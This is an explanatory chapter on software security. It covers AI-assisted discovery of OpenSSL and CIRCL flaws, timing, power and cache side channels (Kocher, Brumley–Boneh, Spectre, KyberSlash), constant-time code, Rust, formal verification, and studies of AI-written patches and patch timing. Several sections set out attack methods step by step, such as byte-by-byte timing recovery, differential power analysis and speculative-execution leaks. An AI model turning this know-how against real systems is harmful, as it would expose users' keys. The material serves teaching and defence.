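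OpenSSL fixed a somewhat similar flaw in September 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) explains that it affected DTLS, a variant of TLS used for internet calls, among other things. If a timer triggered a resend of an old message while the program was partway through sending a longer one, the program started reading from the wrong place and could send other parts of its memory unencrypted. The flaw may be much harder to exploit than Heartbleed, because OpenSSL hasn't established whether an attacker can cause the resend at the right moment.

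### How often the mathematics is at fault

These famous cases could be unrepresentative, so larger collections are useful. In *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities reported between January 2011 and May 2014. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries. The other 83% were in applications that misused the libraries, for example by encrypting data with a key written into the program, where anyone with a copy of the program can find it.

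In *You Really Shouldn’t Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) studied vulnerabilities of every kind in eight cryptographic libraries. Memory errors, such as buffer overflows, were more common than cryptographic mistakes, accounting for 37.2% of the vulnerabilities compared with 27.2%.

The two sets of percentages can't be combined, because Lazar and colleagues counted only cryptographic vulnerabilities, while Blessing and colleagues also counted ordinary bugs. Simple counts also understate the importance of libraries, because a mistake in OpenSSL can expose the users of thousands of programs that depend on it, rather than the users of a single application.

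Semgrep's *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026) reached a similar conclusion more recently. An analyst at Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, kept noticing security advisories in which the mathematics was intact but the code had skipped a check, and tested that impression against GitHub's whole collection of advisories. All three reviews draw on registers of software flaws, which aren't designed to record advances in factoring, so they can't show that the mathematics is sound. They show that when cryptographic software fails, the cause is usually something a programmer can fix.

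### What AI systems have found in cryptographic libraries

Because these flaws are ordinary bugs, AI systems that search code can find them. The startup AISLE began searching OpenSSL with its AI system in August 2025. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, on Schneier on Security, quotes a post in which AISLE says its system discovered all twelve. Three earlier finds bring the total to 15, including 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with CVE numbers from 2025. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, people choose the system's targets and review its reports on important projects.

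OpenSSL's list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, largely supports AISLE's claim, although it also credits a researcher from another company with one of the twelve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some of the flaws dated back to 1998. Most caused crashes or memory errors. The most serious, a stack buffer overflow in code that reads encrypted messages, might have let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

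The next large batch, in June 2026, contained more cryptographic mistakes. OpenSSL's list credits Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, alone or with others, for seven of that month's 17 flaws, none of them a memory error. The list names Anthropic's model Claude for only one flaw, a memory error that Thai Duong of Calif reported. But Gaynor co-wrote *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), so a model may well have helped with the seven credited to him.

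One of Gaynor's finds was another case of a repeated nonce. OCB, a way of encrypting long messages with the cipher AES, needs a different nonce, or starting value, for each message. An OpenSSL function accepted the nonce but ignored it, so every message under the same key started from the same state. Without breaking AES, an eavesdropper could learn about the contents by comparing messages, and in some cases an attacker could forge a message after seeing a single real one.

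Like other logic bugs, this one causes no crash or sanitizer report. Even a test that encrypts and then decrypts a message still recovers the original text, because both steps ignore the value. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a trial of four ways to find logic bugs with language models, in which the simplest methods worked best.

Another of the seven let an attacker recover a private key used for *Diffie–Hellman key exchange*, a method by which two computers agree on a shared secret. Each computer raises a number received from the other to the power of its own secret exponent. A dishonest partner can send a number whose powers take only a few different values. If there are three values, for example, the result reveals the remainder when the exponent is divided by 3. OpenSSL's check meant to reject such numbers relied on a value that the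 dishonest partner had also supplied.

A few remainders are enough to determine the whole exponent. Suppose the exponent is between 0 and 104 and leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. It must be 52. The attacker finds it by searching 3 possibilities, then 5, then 7, instead of all 105. With real keys, this reduction turns an infeasible discrete logarithm into a series of easy ones.

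OpenSSL rated this flaw low severity because few systems use this type of key in a way that an attacker could exploit. The OCB flaw affected only applications that combined that mode with a function whose documentation advises against using it, and it did not affect ordinary web traffic. The number of flaws found with AI assistance is therefore a poor measure of how many keys were in danger.

AI systems have also found serious mistakes in less widely used libraries. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports seven confirmed bugs in CIRCL, an experimental library from Cloudflare. The worst was in code for splitting an RSA key among several people. The code stored whole numbers in a format meant for decimals, which can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion, so 9,007,199,254,740,993 silently becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992. Chaliasos and Pham work for a company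 that sells AI code audits, but Cloudflare has fixed all seven bugs.

### What the mathematics still protects

None of these failures made it easier to factor a properly generated modulus or to compute discrete logarithms in general. Finding a buffer overflow today won't decrypt recorded traffic that the same software encrypted correctly yesterday, unless the keys leak. Forging a signature that correct software will accept still requires obtaining the private key or solving the underlying problem.

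A stolen server key doesn't always expose old traffic. In older versions of TLS, a browser often chose a session key and sent it to the server encrypted with the server's RSA key. An attacker who later stole the RSA key, for example through Heartbleed, could decrypt every such session they had recorded. Newer versions create a fresh Diffie–Hellman secret for each connection and delete it afterwards. The server uses its long-term key only to prove its identity, so an attacker who steals it can impersonate the server from then on but can't read earlier sessions.

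This protection still depends on unproved assumptions. A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor RSA moduli and compute discrete logarithms quickly, so cryptographers are developing replacements. One candidate, a signature scheme called HAWK, is weaker than its designers thought. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK and on a shortened version of AES.

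According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the first attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Key strength is normally measured in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The second attack is 200 to 800 times better than the previous best attack on AES with seven rounds of scrambling. Each result cost about $100,000. Neither attack exposes anyone's data, because HAWK isn't in use and AES in practice has at least ten rounds. But the weakness in HAWK is in the scheme itself, unlike the bugs in OpenSSL and CIRCL, so fixing a program that implements HAWK wouldn't restore the lost strength.

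## How do timing, power and other side channels expose keys?

A cryptographic program can give correct answers every time and still give away its key. A *side channel* is information that leaks through how a computation runs, such as its duration or power use. The simplest example is a server that compares a 16-byte secret with whatever a stranger sends:

```
for i = 0 to 15
    if (guess[i] != secret[i]) return false
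return true
```

The loop stops at the first wrong byte, so a guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the slowest one and move on to the second. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas the secret has 256¹⁶ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A fuzzer gets through the four-byte lock in the same way, but its feedback comes from the branches the program takes rather than a clock.

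Programmers do write such loops. Baez and colleagues reproduce one that compares passwords in Apache WSS4J, a Java library for securing web services.

### Measuring through noise

In practice, the extra pass through the loop might add 10 nanoseconds, while the server's response time varies by 1,000 nanoseconds for unrelated reasons. A single measurement is then useless, but an average of many is not. Averaging n measurements shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so telling apart a difference D under noise S takes on the order of

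**(S / D)²**

measurements. Here that is (1,000 / 10)² = 10,000 for each guess, or about 41 million for the whole secret. At a thousand tries a second, this takes 11 hours. After 10,000 measurements the remaining noise is still as large as the difference, so a reliable attack needs at least ten times as many and would take days or weeks. That is slow, but guessing the secret without the clock would take far longer than the age of the universe.

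### Reading a key one bit at a time

RSA and Diffie–Hellman programs raise a number y to a secret exponent and keep the remainder after division by a public number. A common method works through the exponent's binary digits, or bits. It squares the running result at each new bit, and also multiplies by y if the bit is 1. The exponent 13 is 1101 in binary, so the program does the following:

- 1: start with y
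- 1: square to get y², then multiply to get y³
- 0: square to get y⁶
- 1: square to get y¹², then multiply to get y¹³

Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) that the total time can reveal all of the key's bits, not just how many are 1, if the attacker can time the same key on many known values of y.

The attack works because multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. Suppose the attacker already knows the first ten bits. For each y, they can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point and work out whether the next multiplication would be slow. If the victim's total times tend to be longer for the values of y that would make it slow, the victim performed that multiplication, and the eleventh bit is 1. Otherwise the bit is 0. The attacker can reuse the same measurements for the next bit.

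Kocher tested this on a 256-bit exponent, using software that handled two bits at a time. With 250 measurements, the correct guess fitted the timings better than a wrong one in 88.5% of trials. After an occasional wrong guess, the attacker's later predictions stop matching the timings, so the attacker can go back and correct it.

In 2003, *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, by Brumley and Boneh, showed that timing attacks work against web servers. Many people had still thought that a busy server's other work would hide such small differences in timing. Brumley and Boneh attacked OpenSSL, which sped up RSA by calculating separately with each of the two secret primes. That defeated Kocher's method but created another leak, because the time to decrypt a number changed abruptly when the number passed a multiple of one of the primes.

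The attacker could therefore search for the smaller prime by choosing numbers and learning whether the prime was above or below each one. Each answer gave one bit. The prime had 512 bits, but a known algorithm could work out the rest from the first 256. For each bit, Brumley and Boneh timed two groups of 400 numbers, seven times each, which comes to 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries. A typical attack took about two hours, and the method worked against a web server in another building half a mile away, behind three routers.

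The leak depended on small details of the program. Fewer than 359,000 queries were enough to recover the key from a version compiled without optimisation. In another test, adding six instructions that do nothing reversed the direction of the time difference for one bit. A developer who finds no leak in one version therefore can't assume the next version is safe.

### Measuring a chip's power use

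The power that a chip draws depends on the instructions it carries out and, more faintly, on the data. In *simple power analysis*, the attacker reads the key from a single recording, for example by seeing where the chip multiplied as well as squared. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, introduced a statistical method in 1999 for leaks too faint to see. They demonstrated it on DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key:

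1. The attacker records the chip's power use during, say, 1,000 encryptions, along with the encrypted results.
2. They guess six bits of the key. For each encryption, the guess predicts one bit that the chip must have handled along the way.
3. They sort the recordings into two piles according to that predicted bit, average each pile and subtract one average from the other.
4. If the guess is wrong, the piles are effectively random and the difference is close to zero. If it is right, the difference has spikes at the moments when the chip handled the bit.

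Each group of six key bits has only 64 possible values. The attacker tests 8 × 64 = 512 guesses to find eight groups, which make up 48 bits of the key, and then tries the 256 possible values of the remaining eight bits. Without the power recordings, the attacker would have to search up to 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 quadrillion.

Equipment for power analysis cost less than $400 at the time. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun had used the technique to extract keys from almost 50 products.

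### Leaks built into processors

In 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that work even if the software has no flaw. This fragment, simplified from an example in Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, looks safe because it checks `x` before using it:

```
if (x < length of a)
    y = b[a[x]]
```

The length of `a` may be in main memory, and fetching it can take hundreds of processor cycles. While it waits, a modern processor guesses the outcome of the check and executes the instructions that would come next, which is called *speculative execution*. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results.

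But it doesn't undo changes to the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose an attacker supplies an `x` beyond the end of `a`, where the program keeps a secret byte with the value 75. The processor runs ahead, reads the 75 and loads entry 75 of `b` into the cache. It then discovers the mistake and discards `y`. The attacker times how long each entry of `b` takes to read, finds that entry 75 is unusually fast, and has learned the secret. (In the original example, the entries are spaced far enough apart for the cache to store them separately.)

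The last-name program needed an extra length check, but this program already has one. Someone who read only its text, or used an analyser that relies on the processor following that text, would correctly conclude that it never uses an `x` that is too large. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues confirmed the attack on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based phone chips. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the browser running it, and any web page can contain such a program.

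Meltdown exploited a separate weakness in Intel processors. When a program tried to read the kernel's memory, the processor stopped it, but only after executing later instructions that used the forbidden data and left a trace in the cache. Operating systems soon had a patch for Meltdown, but it didn't protect against Spectre.

Researchers still find new leaks of this kind. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Branch Target Reuse, an attack on the compilers that browsers and operating system kernels use to translate code while it runs. *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (SC Media, 2026) describes a leak in Chinese-made processors that can reveal disk-encryption keys, even to a program inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer meant to be isolated from the real one). Software can't fix this leak, so owners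 have to replace the processor or turn off *hyperthreading*, a feature that lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

### New mathematics with old leaks

NIST has standardised ML-KEM, a replacement designed to resist quantum computers and based on a scheme called Kyber. It relies on a different hardness assumption, but software still has to calculate with a secret key. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) describes two timing leaks in several Kyber programs, including the official one.

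The programmers had avoided branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets, but the code divided secret-dependent numbers by 3,329. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which takes the same time for all numbers on most processors. But when the compiler GCC is set to minimize program size, it generally keeps the division, which takes longer for some numbers than for others.

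A Kyber key consists of hundreds of small numbers, each between −3 and 3 in the smallest version, Kyber512. An attacker can send a message that makes the program calculate 208 − 72 × s modulo 3,329, where s is one of these numbers, and use the result in the division. If s is 3, the calculation gives −8, which becomes 3,321 and makes the division slow. Any other s gives a result between 64 and 424, and the division is about 20 processor cycles faster. The attacker can distinguish the remaining values of s with other messages.

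On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small, cheap computer, this attack recovered the whole key in all ten tests, each within two to four hours. The second leak exposed keys on a simple microcontroller in about four minutes, after 6,144 decryptions. On a faster processor of a kind used in phones, the one successful test required almost 37 million decryptions. Developers of the affected libraries quickly fixed the problem.

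*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) lists the work required to attack ML-KEM-768, the middle of the three versions, as 161 for a leading mathematical attack and 20.8 and 25 for the two KyberSlash attacks. These figures are evidently exponents of two, since 2²⁰·⁸ is about 1.8 million, the maximum number of decryptions that the Raspberry Pi attack used, and 2²⁵ is close to the 37 million. No plausible correction would close the gap between 2¹⁶¹ and 2²⁵, although the comparison is rough because the first figure counts calculations, the others count requests to the victim's device, and the Raspberry Pi attack was on Kyber512.

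Moving the calculation from software into a dedicated circuit doesn't remove the problem either. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) describes tests of one step of ML-KEM on a reprogrammable chip, with and without protection. The researchers concluded from the power and electromagnetic measurements that ML-KEM needs stronger protection.

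### Constant-time code and what undoes it

The most direct defence against timing attacks is *constant-time code*, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory locations depend on secrets. The comparison at the start of this section can be rewritten like this:

```
difference = 0
for i = 0 to 15
    difference = difference | (guess[i] ^ secret[i])
return (difference == 0)
```

`^` (XOR) gives zero only if the two bytes are equal, and `|` (OR) preserves any nonzero bit from earlier passes. The loop always runs 16 times. This adds almost no time here, but in larger calculations every case must take as long as the slowest one, so programmers can't use many shortcuts.

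Compilers can undo this work, because they have to preserve a program's results but not its timing. Since the answer is settled as soon as `difference` is nonzero, a compiler could put the early exit back. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such cases in eight widely used cryptographic libraries, compiled for six types of processor. In 44,604 tests, they found secret-dependent operations in five of the libraries. Compilers had introduced many of them, including some in code that researchers had formally verified to be free of such leaks.

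Schneider and colleagues didn't measure how many of these operations an attacker could exploit, and some may be harmless. Their tool also ignored instructions whose duration depends on the data they process, so it would have missed KyberSlash.

Even if the compiler preserves the code's structure, the processor may not run it in constant time. Bernstein and colleagues point out that many processors change their clock speed according to their power use. A power leak then becomes a timing leak, which an attacker may be able to measure remotely. Kurir's *Ne moraju da vam hakuju računar kako bi otkrili vaše tajne* describes two attacks on features meant to improve efficiency. Hertzbleed (2022) exploited changes in clock speed, and GoFetch (2024) exploited a part of Apple's chips that predicts which data a program will need.

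### Other defences and their costs

Adding a random delay to each response is less effective than it seems. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a system with 1,000 measurements when its timings vary by 10 milliseconds. A random delay that varies by a second makes the noise 100 times larger, so the attack needs 100² times as many measurements, or 10 million. That may stop most attackers, but each response would take several seconds longer on average.

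For RSA, *blinding* works much better. The program multiplies the incoming number by a random factor before decrypting it, then removes the factor's effect from the result. The attacker no longer knows which number the program is working on, so they can't predict which steps will be slow. Blinding defeated Brumley and Boneh's attack, and OpenSSL now uses it by default. They report that it makes decryption 2% to 10% slower.

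*Masking* protects against power analysis by splitting each secret value into random parts. To mask the byte 75, a chip could pick a random number such as 200 and store 200 and 131, because 200 XOR 131 is 75. Neither number alone reveals anything about 75, and the chip picks a new random number each time. Calculating with both parts at least doubles the work for the masked steps. An attacker can still try to combine measurements of the parts. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) mentions attacks on a masked version of Kyber that processed its parts one after another.

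Manufacturers can also shield a chip, which makes it larger and more expensive. Kocher and colleagues noted in their work on power analysis that shielding weakens the signal without eliminating it, so an attacker with enough measurements may still succeed. They also suggested changing the key after each use, for example by hashing it, so that measurements of one key don't help with the next.

Some tools look for leaks automatically. Bernstein and colleagues extended the testing tool Valgrind to report when a program uses secret data in an instruction whose duration varies. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic programs and found several potential leaks. Baez and colleagues studied *differential fuzzing*, which runs a program on two secrets with the same public input and searches for the largest difference in resource use. For the WSS4J comparison, an hour of fuzzing found two secrets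 whose runs differed by 96 instructions. Neither method can prove that a program has no leaks.

### What an attacker needs

To measure a chip's power use, an attacker usually has to attach equipment to the device or place it nearby, so the risk is serious for a stolen bank card but much lower for a server in a locked building. Attacks through the cache usually require running code on the victim's machine. This can be easy, because cloud companies rent parts of the same computer to different customers and browsers run code from every website they visit.

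Timing attacks can work over a network, but distance adds noise. If a longer connection made the timings ten times noisier, Brumley and Boneh's attack would need about 100 times as many queries and would take more than eight days instead of two hours. The server's owner might notice the 140 million failed connections. A server that locks an account after ten wrong passwords stops the byte-by-byte attack almost immediately.

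The attacker also needs many measurements of the same secret. Kocher's attack fails if the program picks a new exponent for each calculation, as newer versions of TLS do when they agree on a session key. But the server's long-term signing key stays the same, so it still needs protection.

A measurable leak doesn't necessarily expose a key. ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, generates candidate signatures until one passes its tests. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) reports that each attempt on a small processor takes about 29 milliseconds, with 0.27 milliseconds of noise. Anyone who times a single signature can therefore tell how many attempts it took. The researchers didn't recover a key from these timings or claim that anyone could.

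All of these attacks require measuring a device while it uses the key, so an eavesdropper who has only recorded encrypted messages cannot carry them out.

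## Can defenders prove software safe or patch it fast enough?

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, such as a missing length check or a timing leak, while a defender has to rule out every such flaw. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and its developers have a 99% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they fix all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Defenders can improve these odds by ruling out whole kinds of flaw before release, or try to repair flaws before attackers use them.

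### Rules that a compiler can check

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. But a compiler can enforce a stricter rule that is easy to check and guarantees that every program obeying it is free of certain errors. The compiler will also reject some harmless programs, as Java's did with the variable `x`, and programmers then have to rewrite them.

The programming language Rust applies this idea to memory. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a *reference*. At any time, a value may have any number of references that only read it, or a single one that can change it, but not both. No reference may outlast the value. Here is a violation, in simplified Rust:

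```
names = list("Garcia")
first = &names[0]            // a reference to the first name
names.push("Okafor")         // add a second name
print(first)
```

To make room for the second name, the program may have to move the list elsewhere in memory. `first` would then refer to memory that the program has freed and may be using for something else, an error called *use-after-free*. The compiler rejects the program because `push` changes the list while `first` is still in use. It does this even when the list has room to spare, so nothing moves and the program is harmless. The programmer can simply print the first name before adding the second.

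The ownership rule doesn't cover array lengths. Rust programs generally check those while they run, so a Rust version of the last-name program would stop at the 21st character. An attacker could still use the crash to take a service down, but not to overwrite the return address. Programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations the compiler can't check, and a mistake there can undo the guarantee.

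Google has written much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and in November 2025 Google reported that the share had fallen below 20%. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall over those years only because people found more flaws of other kinds.

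Google also estimated that its Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, and people have had less time to search this newer code, but these limitations are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

### Proving one program correct

People can go further and prove a particular program correct. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers completed their main proof in 2009. They wrote a precise specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then proved that the C code never behaves in a way the specification forbids. They wrote the proof's steps, and a program called Isabelle checked them. The proof implies, among other things, that the C code has no buffer overflows.

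The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The project took roughly 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. At the same rate, a proof for the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 90,000 person-years. The figure could be lower, because the tools now exist, or higher, because nobody designed Linux with a proof in mind. Spring notes that verification is easier when people develop the software and its proof together.

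The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly language were right, and that the hardware worked as described. Researchers later checked the compiled kernel for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The proof of correctness doesn't cover how long operations take, so it doesn't rule out leaks like Spectre.

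Tests of other verified systems found bugs mostly in parts the proofs did not cover. CompCert is a C compiler proven to produce output that behaves like the original program. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. They had reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers, but after six processor-years of tests they had found no case in which CompCert's verified core produced wrong code.

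They did find errors in an unverified part that read the source code. Another bug came from the formal description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid, but it applied to a processor without that limit.

Fonseca and colleagues reported a similar result in 2017 for three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several machines). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. An attacker can still target these parts, but they contain much less code to search than a whole unverified system.

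### Simpler inputs

Code that reads messages from outside is a common source of vulnerabilities, and a proposal called LangSec (language-theoretic security) aims to make it simpler. Its supporters want designers to define exactly which inputs are valid and to keep the input format simple enough that a tool can generate the code to read it. The program should check the whole input against this definition before acting on any of it. With such a check, OpenSSL would have rejected the Heartbleed message because its stated length was wrong.

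Decidability is a reason to keep input formats simple. For complicated formats, no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs accept the same inputs. An algorithm can decide this for *deterministic context-free languages*, which a program can read from left to right while tracking only nesting, as with matching brackets. Spring argues that guarantees about separate programs can't be combined unless the programs communicate in a language this restricted.

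LangSec is easiest to apply to new formats. Browsers still have to read decades of existing web pages and images. Valid input can also be harmful, such as a well-formed request for another customer's invoice.

### Proofs written by AI models

Proofs that software is safe have been rare mainly because they take so much skilled work, and AI models can now do some of that work. A model's proof is easy to check even if the model is unreliable, because a proof checker rejects any invalid step.

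A September 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications tests whether models can write a program and prove that it meets its specification. Success rates were 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean, but the problems differed between languages, so the rates can't be compared directly. VeruSAGE, a December 2025 study, used 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems. The best combination of model and supporting software completed over 80% of them.

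People had already designed those systems and written their specifications, so completing 80% of the proofs isn't the same as doing 80% of the work. A specification can also be too weak. A model could prove that the invoice program never crashes even though the program shows customers each other's invoices.

### Patches that look right

Most software in use has no such proof, so its users depend on patches. Meta (2025) reports that an early Google system for repairing bugs found by fuzzing succeeded 15% of the time. Newer models do better, but the poor results mentioned earlier from the study by Mierczuk and colleagues suggest that difficult repairs are still unreliable.

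1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the details. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six vulnerabilities. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix. Of the remaining 6,080:

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered.
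- 20.1% fixed it but also changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs.
- 53.9% left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both.

TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that the patches rarely introduced new vulnerabilities: 2.3% of those that fixed the old flaw did so, and 2.2% of those that didn't fix it. Patches that failed usually left open some route to the original flaw.

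The share of clean patches also depended on the information in the prompt. It was 31% when the prompt correctly described the flaw and how to fix it, and 15% when the description was wrong. Better bug reports therefore help, but they don't prevent most of the failures.

More than a third of the patches that worked were fragile. In one case, a Java library passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The models' patches often filtered out particular characters, which stopped the known attack but might not stop one written differently. A proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted version.

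Each attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic tests. If both models had a 26% success rate, a clean patch cost about $8 to $11. Checking which patches are clean adds labour costs. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs an hour to check each patch, finding a clean one adds about $385 on average.

These results don't apply to all patches. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet explains that the team chose severe flaws less than about two months old, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. The complete fixes also involved several files, functions or paths through the code, whereas the last-name program needs one extra condition. CyberScoop notes that the study didn't include stronger models such as Mythos, and 1Password acknowledges criticism that its limits on tools and spending may have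 held the models back.

### Fixes that stay in the repository

Even a correct patch may not reach users. Developers usually fix the newest version of their code first and then copy the fix into the releases people are running, a step called *backporting*. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes well-known open source projects that had skipped this step. The fixes were often labelled with the number of a security advisory, so an attacker could find the flaw by reading the project's public history.

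Nisimi says his automated search has produced thousands of results, but these aren't necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities, and his employer sells security products. His explanation is still plausible. He says small teams backport by hand, or set up automation and then forget to use it.

Patching older versions can take considerable work, even for a well-run project. *Daniel's week, August 23, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a week spent on 93 backported fixes for three older versions of curl. Only paying customers get these versions, and everyone else has to move to a newer release.

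### A month without security reports

In June 2026, curl's developers fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release, according to the Russian magazine Хакер (*В curl исправили уязвимость 25-летней давности*, 2026). All were of low or medium severity, and one dated from March 2001. By June, the project had been receiving vulnerability reports at a high rate for about four months. Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would not handle any reports from 1 July to 3 August, except for customers with support contracts.

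In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that the maintainers felt relief within days of starting the break and returned to features they had neglected. No emergency came up, and he ignored the one report emailed to him. He concludes that companies weren't worried, because none bought a support contract to get help during the break. They may not have noticed it. Stenberg says he doesn't yet know whether attackers benefited.

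Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, says that by October curl was receiving about ten reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting. The project then made all low- and medium-severity reports public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit each flaw. He adds that once curl announces fixes, people immediately use AI models to search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes, which brings in more reports.

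### The race after disclosure

Once a patch is public, owners have to install it before attackers work out what it fixes. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites a report by IBM and Red Hat in which serious flaws in applications took an average of 54.81 days to fix, and half of the flaws in third-party components were still unfixed after 358 days. The security company Synack measured a drop in the average time to fix flaws from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026).

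Measurements of exploitation vary even more. VulnCheck found that, among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, The Next Web reports. Attackers used about 23% of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure, according to The Decoder.

By contrast, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* gives an average of minus seven days, so exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. The average can be negative even if some attacks come well after the patch. For example, it is minus seven if attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, another 5 days before and a third 44 days after.

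If owners fix flaws at a constant rate, the two IBM and Red Hat figures imply the following:

| Kind of flaw | Still unfixed after 4 days | After 80 days |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws in applications | 93% | 23% |
| Flaws in third-party components | 99% | 86% |

This model is rough, since organisations fix an actively exploited flaw sooner than others, but four days is a realistic deadline. In February 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software within four days of its disclosure. The AI research agent Hacktron had found the flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now recommends patching within three days when there is evidence of exploitation and the impact is high or the system is publicly exposed.

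Installing patches that fast takes a lot of work. IBM and Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in a common Java component and estimated that 285,000 applications would need repair. This would take 5.7 million engineering hours, or 20 hours per application, even though the component itself would need only one fix.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares discovery with exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. They counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

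Exploited zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Exploited *n-days* (flaws that are already public and patched) rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, which accounts for more than half of the combined increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that attackers may be using AI to compare versions of a program and turn patches into exploits, but the counts aren't enough to confirm this.

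### Who gains from cheap discovery?

The strongest argument for defenders is that they can find flaws before release. Developers have the source code, know what the program is meant to do and can run a model on every change. Flaws they catch before release never reach users, so they don't need an urgent patch. Attackers often have only the compiled program and must look for flaws the developers missed. Safe languages and proofs then keep some kinds of flaw from coming back. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever after a dangerous transition.

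The strongest argument that attackers have the advantage is that they can wait for a defender to publish a fix, work out the flaw from it and look for machines without the fix, instead of having to find the flaw first. Delaying publication may not help much. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues while a flaw is supposed to be secret.

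An unreliable model is also more useful to attackers than to defenders. If it succeeds one time in four, attackers can find the working exploit by running each one, but defenders may miss a faulty patch because it passes all their tests.

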